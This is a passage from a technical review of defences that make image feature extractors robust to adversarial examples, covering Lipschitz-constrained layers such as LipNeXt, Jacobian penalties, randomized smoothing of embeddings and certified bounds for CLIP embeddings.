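SAM improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is unusual for a defence. But its accuracy under attack was less than half that of either form of adversarial training, and the attack was small. Zhang and colleagues recommend it when clean accuracy matters most and some extra robustness is welcome.

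They explain the gain by trading changes in inputs for changes in weights, as Petzka and colleagues do, and they add a toy model. In the model, one input coordinate predicts the class fairly well and is hard for an attacker to reverse, while many others each carry a weak signal of average size η and are easy to reverse. Adversarial training with input changes of size a multiplies the relative weight on the reliable coordinate by η/(η − a). SAM with weight changes of size a multiplies it by about 1 + 2a²/3. With η = 0.2 and a = 0.1, adversarial training doubles that relative weight and SAM raises it by 0.7%. Changes to inputs and weights are not directly comparable, but the model is consistent with the measurements, in which SAM's effect is real but much weaker than that of adversarial training.

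Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, dispute that SAM works by making networks rely on sturdier patterns. They distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. Some exploit fragile patterns that help predict the class, so these examples also affect other networks trained on the same data. Others, which the researchers call adversarial bugs, exploit quirks of one network. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and measure how much the attack changes the copies' combined output.

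SAM protected networks against adversarial bugs, but against the other kind of adversarial example it did about as well as ordinary training. Crawford and colleagues also found that bugs make up a large share of successful attacks only when the permitted change is small. This would help explain why SAM does fairly well at a distance of 0.125, and it suggests that the benefit shrinks as the permitted change grows.

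During adversarial training, networks often keep improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much the loss on attacked images changes when the weights change, and found that the more robust networks lay in flatter regions. This loss already includes the attacks, so a flat minimum may help robustness carry over to new images. The finding does not show that flatness would produce robustness in a network trained only on clean images.

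## How is a feature extractor given a small Lipschitz constant?

Most defences of this kind act on the extractor itself, because a flat loss does not stop it from stretching distances. One approach builds the network only from layers that cannot stretch distances, which gives a proven bound for every input. Another adds a penalty for large weights or steep derivatives to the training loss. A third compares each training image with a noisy copy and penalises the network if their embeddings lie too far apart. The second and third approaches are easy to add to an existing network, but they either give a very loose bound or encourage a small constant without guaranteeing one.

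### Dividing a layer by its spectral norm

If every layer in a chain has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then by the product rule so does the whole chain. The simplest way to obtain such a layer is spectral normalisation, which divides the weight matrix W by its spectral norm.

Computing the spectral norm exactly at every training step is slow, so most implementations estimate it by power iteration. It starts with a unit vector v, then repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ and rescales the result to length 1. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm.

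Suppose W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and v starts as (1, 0).

1. Wv is (3, 4), which has length 5. This is the first estimate.
2. Multiplying (3, 4) by Wᵀ gives (25, 20), and rescaling gives the new v, (0.78, 0.62).
3. Wv is now (2.34, 6.25), which has length 6.67. This is the second estimate.

The true spectral norm is √45, or 6.71. The estimate can never exceed the norm, because it measures how much W stretches one particular vector. Dividing W by 6.67 gives the layer a constant of about 1.005, so the product bound for fifty such layers is about 1.3 instead of 1. During training this error usually stays small, because the weights change slowly and each update can start from the previous v. For a certificate, Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. In this example, the entries of WᵀW are 25, 20, 20 and 25. The square root of the sum of their squares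 is 45.3, and the square root of that is 6.73, which is an upper bound on the norm.

A convolution is also a linear map, but its spectral norm depends on the size of the image it acts on. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend computing the norm for the image size the network will receive in use.

### Why orthogonal layers keep gradients from shrinking

Spectral normalisation limits the largest singular value but leaves the others small. In the example, exact division leaves singular values of 1 and 1/3. A signal in the weaker direction shrinks to a third of its length, and ten layers whose weak directions line up would shrink it by a factor of 59,049.

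Gradients shrink in the same way, because backpropagation multiplies them by the transposed weight matrices, which have the same singular values as the originals. The early layers therefore receive a very weak training signal. The trained network also tends to have much smaller slopes than its bound of 1 allows, which leads to small margins and therefore small certified radii.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1. If WᵀW is the identity matrix, then for every vector x

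‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖².

The transpose of a square orthogonal matrix is also orthogonal, so gradients keep their length as well. The orthogonal matrix closest to the example W has rows (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and it rotates the plane by about 27 degrees. A layer that reduces the number of coordinates cannot preserve every distance, but Luo and colleagues show that it can have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1.

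The ReLU activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative values to zero and blocks their gradients. GroupSort, a common replacement, divides the values into small groups and sorts each one, so (−2, 3) becomes (3, −2). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of both the vector and the gradient. Taking absolute values also preserves both lengths.

### Keeping the weights orthogonal

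An ordinary training step would quickly make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by where they impose the constraint.

One remedy is to penalise the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty is the same as one step of Björck orthogonalisation, an older algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The step changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Only a few such steps are practical after each training update, so the layers end up close to orthogonal but without a strict bound on the Lipschitz constant.

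Other methods train an unrestricted matrix A and convert it into an orthogonal one every time the network runs. One conversion takes the matrix exponential of A − Aᵀ. In two dimensions, A − Aᵀ has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0) for some number t, and its exponential is a rotation by t radians. Any A gives a layer with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, but the conversion adds work to every training step. For convolutions, several methods use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into one small matrix per frequency, each of which must have a norm of at most 1.

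The third remedy changes the optimiser. The new optimiser starts from an orthogonal W and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step, so W stays orthogonal.

Residual blocks need a different construction, because adding x to the output of a layer with a constant of 1 can give a constant of 2. One solution is the block

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The block's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which ReLUs are active. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The block therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as long as the value of ‖W‖ used in the formula is not an underestimate.

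### Why standard attention has no global bound

A transformer splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a vector. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from dot products between these vectors, so the input determines both the vectors and the weights.

A small example shows why dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are three tokens that are single numbers, 0, a and −a, and all the learned weights are 1. The first token's dot products with all three tokens are zero, so each token gets equal attention weight and the first output is 0. If the first token rises by a tiny amount t, attention weight shifts from −a to a, and the output rises by about t(2a² + 1)/3. The slope is 1 for a = 1, about 67 for a = 10 and about 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases.

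One replacement for dot-product attention scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between them. Its Lipschitz constant has a global bound, but the bound grows with the length of the sequence. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends mainly on the angle between two vectors rather than their lengths. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides a token's coordinates by their spread and becomes arbitrarily steep as that spread approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and regard these designs as more useful for stabilising training.

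*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) moves information between positions by shifting some channels one pixel up, down, left or right, instead of using attention or convolution. A shift only rearranges values, so it preserves the distance between any two inputs if values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Hu and colleagues prove that, among convolutions that treat each channel separately, only shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve every distance. Averaging neighbouring pixels, for example, does not, because it would erase a fine checkerboard pattern.

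Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after each shift, and the activation takes the absolute value of some channels. Finally, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, and these lengths form the embedding. Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the extractor cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracies in the comparison by Hu and colleagues, except at one radius on CIFAR-10 without extra training images. Its main earlier competitor is BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii. "Extra images" are synthetic pictures from a diffusion model.

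| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

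Without extra images, the larger LipNeXt has better clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set. Extra images help more than a better architecture. They add 7.7 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255, while BRONet and LipNeXt differ by 0.6 points at a similar size.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. LiResNet is a convolutional network from 2023.

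| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt leads by only half a point over a network with less than a twentieth of its parameters, although LipNeXt did not use extra images on ImageNet. The gain is larger at a radius of 1 and seems to come partly from size. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling its depth from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points.

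A later paper, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), also reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several imaging benchmarks. Its network adds internal randomness to layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the whole network has a constant of at most 2.

A network's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks lies between its certified accuracy and its clean accuracy, which limits how far certified accuracy can fall below it. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is at most 11 points at a radius of 36/255, 24 at 72/255 and 37 at 108/255. For the ImageNet networks, it is at most 16 points at 36/255 and 19 at a radius of 1. The actual gaps are smaller if attacks succeed on some images. We cannot use these limits to compare LipNeXt with an adversarially trained network, which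 may withstand ℓ2 attacks better but has no certificate. Results for ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 are not comparable either, because those perturbations can be much larger in ℓ2 norm.

### What a proved constant costs

Keeping the Lipschitz constant small adds computation mainly during training, though less than it used to. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet takes 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million parameters and 17.8 minutes for LipNeXt with two billion. BRONet uses Fourier transforms and complex numbers, while LipNeXt uses mostly matrix multiplications and can run in fast 16-bit arithmetic.

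The LipNeXt optimiser approximates the matrix exponential by the first few terms of its power series, which is accurate when each update is small. The errors add up, so the optimiser replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. The constant is therefore exactly 1 in theory, but rounding can change it slightly. Brau and colleagues warn that low-precision training makes the bound depend on the arithmetic of the whole system. Computing guaranteed upper bounds on the norms of the final weights would address part of this problem.

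The larger drawback is lower clean accuracy. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0% on ImageNet when trained for a radius of 36/255, but only 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. A network with a constant of 1 can still have tiny margins, so training has to enlarge them. The usual method subtracts an offset from the true class's score when computing the loss. With a constant of 1, an offset of √2 times the desired radius makes the loss reward a lead large enough to certify that radius. Training then loses some accuracy on difficult images while widening the margins on others.

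The constant that works best also depends on the training loss. In an experiment by Chiron and colleagues, a network with a constant of about 32 had well-calibrated confidence and was much more accurate than one with a constant of 1. A low limit on the constant kept the scores from changing fast enough to separate classes that lie close together. Their LiST method adjusts the limit after each pass through the data, lowering it if the network is overconfident and raising it if underconfident. The bound is still proved for the final constant.

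### Penalising the Jacobian

A Jacobian penalty adds a multiple of ‖J(x)‖² to the training loss at each training image x. It works with any differentiable extractor, including one that uses attention.

Computing the whole Jacobian is slow because it has one row for every coordinate of the embedding. A method by Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, which Khan and colleagues describe, uses random projections instead. It computes Jᵀu for a random unit vector u in the embedding space, which takes one backward pass through the network. For an embedding with m coordinates, m times the average of ‖Jᵀu‖² over u is the sum of the squares of the Jacobian's entries. The square root of this sum is the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm.

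Penalising the network's slope at the training images encourages a small slope there but does not guarantee one in the region around them. Gai, Wang and Zhang note in *OTAD* (2024) that such penalties constrain the network in some directions but do not enforce a Lipschitz bound throughout a ball.

Gai and colleagues instead adjust the embeddings after training. For a new image, their method finds the nearest training images and searches for an embedding consistent with a smooth map that passes through the embeddings of those neighbours. If no map within the chosen limits fits, the method relaxes the limits or drops some neighbours. The method must solve an optimisation problem for every prediction, so they also train a faster network to imitate the solutions, though this network can follow the original constraint only approximately.

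### Penalising every layer except the head

Yang and colleagues start from the Jacobian bound on the certified radius, but they penalise the weights because differentiating the Jacobian's norm takes too much time and memory. For a plain network whose activations have slopes of at most 1, the product rule gives

‖J(x)‖² ≤ σ₁² × σ₂² × … × σₙ²,

where σᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i and n is the number of layers in the extractor. Their penalty, the rep-spectral regulariser, replaces the product with a sum:

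(γ/2) × (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²).

The number γ sets the strength. A small sum still limits the product, because the product of n positive numbers is at most their average raised to the power n. The constant therefore has a provable upper bound in a plain network. However, training does not fix the constant's value in advance, and the bound is usually far too loose to certify a useful radius.

The calculation takes little compute. Once power iteration has found the most-stretched direction, the gradient of σ² with respect to the weights has a simple formula. For their ResNet18, Yang and colleagues ran one round of power iteration for every 24 weight updates and applied the penalty only during the last fifth of training.

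An older method adds the head's spectral norm to the same sum. In a small test problem, this older penalty mainly shrank the head's weights and failed to control the extractor's, while the rep-spectral penalty limited the extractor's weights and let the head's grow. Shrinking the head's weights alone does not help, because it leaves the decision boundaries in place.

Yang and colleagues measured robustness with Tangent Attack, which sees only the predicted labels and searches for the shortest ℓ2 change that alters them.

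| Setting | Result of the rep-spectral penalty |
|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer, MNIST | Larger attack distance and smaller loss of accuracy than with the penalty on all layers |
| Same extractor with a new head | Most robust of the three, with no loss of accuracy compared with no penalty |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Better accuracy and robustness than with no penalty, but about equal to the penalty on all layers |
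| Self-supervised ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Slightly better accuracy and robustness than with no penalty |
| ResNet50, moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | Much larger attack distance, with accuracy still about 96% |

The results therefore clearly support leaving out the head for the small MNIST network, but only weakly for ResNet18. The self-supervised experiment used Barlow Twins, which trains an extractor to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. The average gain in robustness was small, though the images that had been easiest to attack became harder to attack.

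In the transfer experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet with the penalty, then fitted a new head and adjusted the extractor only slightly. Adding a penalty during this second stage usually reduced robustness. The best results came from using the penalty only on ImageNet, and the researchers found a similar pattern on data sets of dogs, flowers and indoor scenes. This fits the idea that a robust extractor stays useful when the head changes. But an attack that uses the network's gradients might find smaller adversarial changes than Tangent Attack did.

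### Comparing images with noisy copies

Khan and colleagues penalise stretching directly. For each training image x, they add Gaussian noise to create a neighbour y, then add this term to the loss:

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²).

The term grows with the size of the violation, and a weight λ sets its importance relative to the classification loss. The method needs only one extra forward pass per batch, so it takes much less compute than adversarial training.

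The target in the experiments was L = 0.032, which the extractors often exceeded. The table shows how often they did so on sampled pairs at the end of training, with clean accuracy in brackets. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and Khan and colleagues reduced its images to 64 × 64 pixels.

| λ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% (98.5%) | 100% (78.1%) | 98% (76.4%) |
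| 10 | 25% (98.3%) | 95% (75.5%) | 55% (66.5%) |
| 100 | 4% (98.1%) | 40% (67.0%) | 13% (30.7%) |

The main experiments used λ = 10. At this setting, the average stretch on the sampled pairs was 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10.

The worst-case stretch must be much larger, because random noise rarely points in the most sensitive direction. If the extractor is nearly linear over the length of the noise, the typical stretch is the Jacobian's Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of input values. An MNIST image has 784 values, so an average stretch of 0.028 suggests a Frobenius norm of about 0.78 (0.028 × 28). The MNIST embedding has 16 coordinates, so the Jacobian has at most 16 non-zero singular values, and the largest, which is the spectral norm, must be between 0.20 (0.78/√16) and 0.78. Even 0.20 is six times the target. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a spectral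 norm between 0.56 and 4.5, at least 17 times the target.

The loss therefore behaves much like a Jacobian penalty that stops applying once the Frobenius norm is small enough. Khan and colleagues found that the loss had almost no effect when L was 0.707 or more. They take this to mean that ordinary training already keeps the stretch below that level, though their samples support this only for random directions.

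### Three heads on two extractors

To separate the effect of the extractor from that of the head, Khan and colleagues trained one extractor with the Lipschitz loss and one without. They put three heads on each extractor: a linear head, a support vector machine (SVM) and a prototype head with one prototype per class. The table gives clean accuracy without and then with the Lipschitz loss.

| Head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
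|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% → 98.4% | 79.0% → 76.3% | 73.2% → 65.2% |
| SVM | 98.3% → 98.5% | 78.8% → 76.8% | 78.1% → 68.4% |
| Prototype | 97.8% → 98.1% | 79.2% → 76.5% | 76.4% → 67.2% |

Adding the loss did not lower accuracy on MNIST, but lowered it by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and eight to ten on Imagenette. Part of the drop on Imagenette may come from stopping training too soon, since the constrained extractor learned more slowly and all models trained for 50 passes over the data.

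The gain in robustness was large only on MNIST. Under PGD with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.20, the prototype head on the Lipschitz-trained extractor kept 52.9% accuracy, while all three models without the Lipschitz loss fell to nearly zero. Khan and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest ℓ2 change that alters the label. The average length of this change rose from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the other two heads.

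On CIFAR-10, the prototype head with the Lipschitz loss was the most robust model under PGD, but its average Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.194 with or without the loss. On Imagenette, the distance rose from 0.387 to 0.414 with the loss, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The SVM with the Lipschitz loss was the most robust model there under PGD as long as accuracy was still substantial, and the prototype head with the loss came second. Under the weaker FGSM attack, with changes of up to 17/255, the prototype head with the loss kept only 10.8% accuracy.

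Khan and colleagues report in their results that the Lipschitz loss brought clear gains for the linear and SVM heads on the colour images at small attack sizes, but they say in their discussion that the gains for these heads were confined to MNIST. The choice of head mattered as much as the loss in several tests, and the prototype head was often more robust than the others even without the Lipschitz loss. All the attacks used a single random start, so stronger attacks might reduce these differences.

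A mistake in the early experiments made the defence look much stronger than it was. The attack maximised the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz term, instead of only the part that determines the label. This weakened the attack, so the models appeared more robust until the researchers removed the term from the attack's objective.

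## What can be guaranteed about the embedding itself, with no class labels?

The certified radius of a label depends on a margin, which depends on the head, and many systems have no fixed head. An image search compares a customer's photograph with a gallery of products that may change every day. In few-shot matching, a user registers one or two examples of a new class, and the system compares later inputs with their embeddings. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, gives matching images and texts similar embeddings, so anyone can add a class by describing it. Developers also attach CLIP's image extractor to language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures. The people who train these extractors cannot know what the embeddings will be compared with, so they can only limit how far an attack moves an embedding and leave the margin to be computed later.

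If every layer of an extractor has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, a change to the input moves the embedding by no more than the size of that change. CLIP and many other large extractors use attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant, and retraining them is expensive. Averaging an extractor's embeddings over random noise added to the input gives the averaged embedding a Lipschitz bound without changing the extractor's weights.

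### Averaging an embedding over noise

Let h be any extractor whose embeddings have length at most F. The smoothed extractor g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, embeds each copy with h, and returns the average vector. Randomized smoothing of a classifier does the same with labels and a majority vote. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, prove that

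‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (F/σ) · √(2/π) · ‖x − y‖.

The smoothed extractor therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.80F/σ.

The noisy copies of x and y come from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Where these overlap, the same noisy inputs contribute the same embeddings to both averages, so they cancel in the difference. If x and y are a distance d apart, the share of each distribution that doesn't overlap is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. In the worst case, h maps all of x's non-overlapping share to one vector of length F and all of y's to the opposite vector, so the averages differ by 2F(2Φ(d/2σ) − 1). This expression is steepest at d = 0, where its slope is the constant above.

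The proof does not require h to be continuous. For example, an extractor that returns F for positive numbers and −F for negative ones jumps at zero, but its average over noise is a smooth S-shaped curve. Between x and −x, this curve changes by exactly as much as the bound allows, so no tighter bound holds for every h.

With F = 1, the constant is about 3.2 for σ = 0.25 and 0.8 for σ = 1. More noise lowers the constant, but it also makes noisy copies of different images more alike, which pulls their average embeddings together and shrinks the margins. Ordinary extractors also embed very noisy images poorly. Training h on noisy images gave Wu and colleagues better results at every noise level they tested.

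### A guarantee for nearest-neighbour search

Suppose the gallery image nearest to a query has the right label. Let m be the distance from the query's embedding to the nearest gallery image with a wrong label, minus the distance to the nearest one with the right label. Then m/2 is the half-difference margin of a prototype head whose prototypes are the gallery images, so the nearest image still has the right label if an attack moves the query's embedding by less than m/2.

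The argument also works without labels if we treat every gallery image as its own class. Then m is the gap between the nearest and second-nearest images, and the proof guarantees that the search returns the same image.

Dividing m/2 by the Lipschitz constant L gives a certified radius of m/(2L). Wu and colleagues use the full curve instead of its steepest slope, which gives

r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(½ + m/(8F)).

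Suppose F = 1 and σ = 0.5, and the two distances are 0.7 and 0.3, so m = 0.4. The constant is 1.60, and the simple formula gives a radius of 0.2/1.60 = 0.125. The full curve gives 0.126. The two radii are always close, because embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so m cannot exceed 2, and at m = 2 the formulas give 1.25σ and 1.35σ. With σ = 0.5, this method cannot certify a radius above 0.67 for any query.

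In practice, g has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Wu and colleagues use 100,000 copies per image and subtract from m an allowance for sampling error. For their embeddings of 128 numbers and a failure probability of 1%, their formula gives an allowance of 0.068. In the example, this lowers m to 0.332 and the radius to 0.104. With 1,000 copies, the allowance would be 0.68, which is more than the margin.

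The computation took about three minutes per image on one graphics card. Gallery images need the same averaging, but only once. In a test on product photographs with σ = 1, about 4% of the correctly matched queries lost their certificate because of the allowance, and with 10,000 copies 14% did.

### Certifying the direction of a CLIP embedding

CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between an image's embeddings before and after an attack.

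Let c be the average cosine between the clean embedding of x and the embeddings of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. For every attack of ℓ2 length at most e, the cosine between the clean embedding and the smoothed embedding of the attacked image is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − e/σ) − 1,

provided that this is positive. The proof uses a result from randomized smoothing. If we average any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise and then apply Φ⁻¹, the result changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Here the function is the cosine with the clean embedding, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

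With c = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, S is 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(S) is 1.28. An attack of length 0.25 then leaves a cosine of at least 0.57, and an attack of length 0.30 leaves at least 0.5.

CLIP's embeddings vary so much under noise that this certifies little. Xia and colleagues therefore add two small networks, together called the Gaussian Smoothness Booster. One removes noise from the image before CLIP processes it, and the other corrects the embedding afterwards. Training pulls the embeddings of noisy copies towards that of the clean image, uses no labels, and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged.

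The test used 2,500 ImageNet images from 50 classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. At σ = 0.5, the module raised the average radius within which the cosine stays above 0.5 from 0.101 to 0.455. For attacks of length 0.25, the share of images with that guarantee rose from 2.6% to 94.3%. For attacks of length 0.75, the share was 0.8% even with the module.

### From cosine similarity to a retrieved caption

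CLIP picks the caption whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding, so the text embeddings act as the weight vectors of a linear head. If the best caption's cosine similarity exceeds another's by a, and the two text embeddings are a distance D apart, the image embedding is a/D from the boundary between them. The best caption is guaranteed to stay ahead of the other as long as the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked image embeddings stays above √(1 − (a/D)²).

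Certifying a lead of 0.6 over a caption in a perpendicular direction (D = 1.41) requires a cosine of 0.91, while certifying a lead of 0.05 over a similar caption (D = 0.63) requires 0.997. Similar captions are therefore much harder to certify.

The table gives CLIP's results with the module. In the ImageNet test, a trained head chooses among the 50 classes. In the COCO test, CLIP picks a caption for each of 5,000 photographs without further training on the task.

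| Task | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0 | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.5 | 95.9% | 86.7% | 79.0% | 72.6% |
| COCO, best caption | 0.125 | 56.1% | 51.9% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| COCO, best caption | 0.25 | 56.1% | 45.2% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| COCO, best caption | 0.5 | 56.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

The ImageNet figures are about as good as those of ordinary randomized smoothing with the same module, which certified 79.0% at a radius of 0.25 and 73.3% at 0.5, but they don't show that CLIP's embedding is enough by itself. At a radius of 0.75, Xia and colleagues certify the label of 63.6% of the images, although only 0.8% of the embeddings are guaranteed to keep a cosine of at least 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and at most two classes can contain an embedding whose label stays the same out to more than 60 degrees in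 every direction. The label certificates must therefore come from smoothing the trained head's output, not from the bound on CLIP's embedding.

The COCO test has no trained head, so it better tests a guarantee for unknown comparison sets. Its results are much weaker, and its largest radii are puzzling. At σ = 0.25, 9.3% of the photographs have a certified radius of at least 0.5, but with the same module and noise level, 0.0% of the ImageNet embeddings were guaranteed to keep a cosine similarity of 0.5 at that distance.

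Xia and colleagues also attached the smoothed extractor to LLaVA, this time with eight noisy copies per image and no certificate. Under a strong attack with ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255, smoothing raised accuracy on a ten-class task from 3.8% to 87.2%. Using eight copies instead of one increased the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

The attacks in the ImageNet test were probably too weak to measure how robust the labels are. CLIP's accuracy stayed at about 86% as the maximum ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose from 0.5 to 16. The attacks were designed to lower the cosine similarity with the clean embedding, and an attack designed to change the label might be much more effective at doing so.

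### Adding the noise part-way through the network

Randomized smoothing is slow because every noisy copy passes through the whole network. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) run the early layers once and add the noise to those layers' output. The later layers form a smoothed head, and the label stays the same as long as the intermediate vector moves less than some distance R. The early layers are orthogonal and have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so by the composition theorem any input change smaller than R also does not change the label.

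The table shows what this saves at σ = 0.25, with about half of the layers before the noise.

| Data set | Where the noise enters | Time per image | Accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Input | 11.2 s | 80.8% | 0.472 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half-way | 7.9 s | 77.6% | 0.444 |
| ImageNet | Input | 99.8 s | 73.9% | 0.654 |
| ImageNet | Half-way | 47.9 s | 69.7% | 0.532 |

Each noisy copy takes less time because it passes through fewer layers, not because the vectors are smaller. On CIFAR-10, the intermediate vector had more than ten times as many values as the image. Adding the noise after 13 of the 18 layers cut the time to 6.1 seconds, but accuracy fell to 71.3%.

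Zeng and colleagues certify labels, but their method should carry over to embeddings. If the early layers have Lipschitz constant L and we average the final embedding over noise added after those layers, the whole extractor's constant is at most 0.80LF/σ.

### Autoencoders with a guaranteed reconstruction

A variational autoencoder has no class labels, so a guarantee has to limit how far an attack can move its reconstruction. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) build the encoder and decoder from orthogonal layers, scaled to give each network a chosen Lipschitz constant. Because the encoder's output is random, they can guarantee only a probability that the reconstruction stays within the limit.

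Let b be the constant of the encoder's mean and a that of the decoder, and let s be the length of the vector of noise levels, which is the same for every input. With probability greater than p, the reconstruction moves by at most r for every input change shorter than

√((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4s²) / b.

A second formula sometimes gives a larger distance. Both formulas hold for every input and depend only on numbers the designer can choose before training.

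In their MNIST experiments, Barrett and colleagues used r = 8, p = 0.5 and s = 0.1. The guarantee covers input changes up to 0.22 with a = b = 5, but only up to 0.05 with a = b = 10. An allowance of 8 is large because it would let 64 of the 784 pixels turn from black to white.

In the experiments, Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 were useful. Smaller constants made the reconstructions too poor, and larger ones made the model no more robust than an ordinary autoencoder. Successful attacks needed larger input changes than the guarantee covers, so the bound is valid but loose. The networks had only three fully connected layers in each part.

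### Fine-tuning CLIP against attacks on its embedding

Adversarial training can also do without labels. FARE, an earlier method, searches for the change to each image that moves its embedding furthest from the original CLIP embedding, then trains the extractor to reduce that distance. Strong attacks make this training unstable, and accuracy on clean images can drop sharply.

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, add a constraint on clean images. If φ₀ is the original extractor and φ the new one, then

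‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖φ₀(x)‖².

A small extra network assigns each image a penalty weight, which training raises when the image violates the constraint. At similar clean accuracy, this method gave higher accuracy under attack than adding the same distance to the loss with a fixed weight.

Khodabandeh and colleagues show that the constraint limits the change in an image's cosine with any text to 2√ρ. With ρ = 0.1 this limit is 0.63, and even the tightest possible limit is 0.32, so a caption that leads by 0.05 could still lose the top rank on a clean image. Like other adversarial training, the method guarantees nothing for attacked images, so its reported robustness is empirical.

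Xia and colleagues' tests show how much such figures depend on the attack. With FARE's extractor, LLaVA's accuracy on the ten-class task was 55.4% under one attack and 24.8% under a stronger one with the same limit of 16/255. Smoothing the extractor raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 66.2%, which is also an empirical result.

### Why different inputs must stay apart

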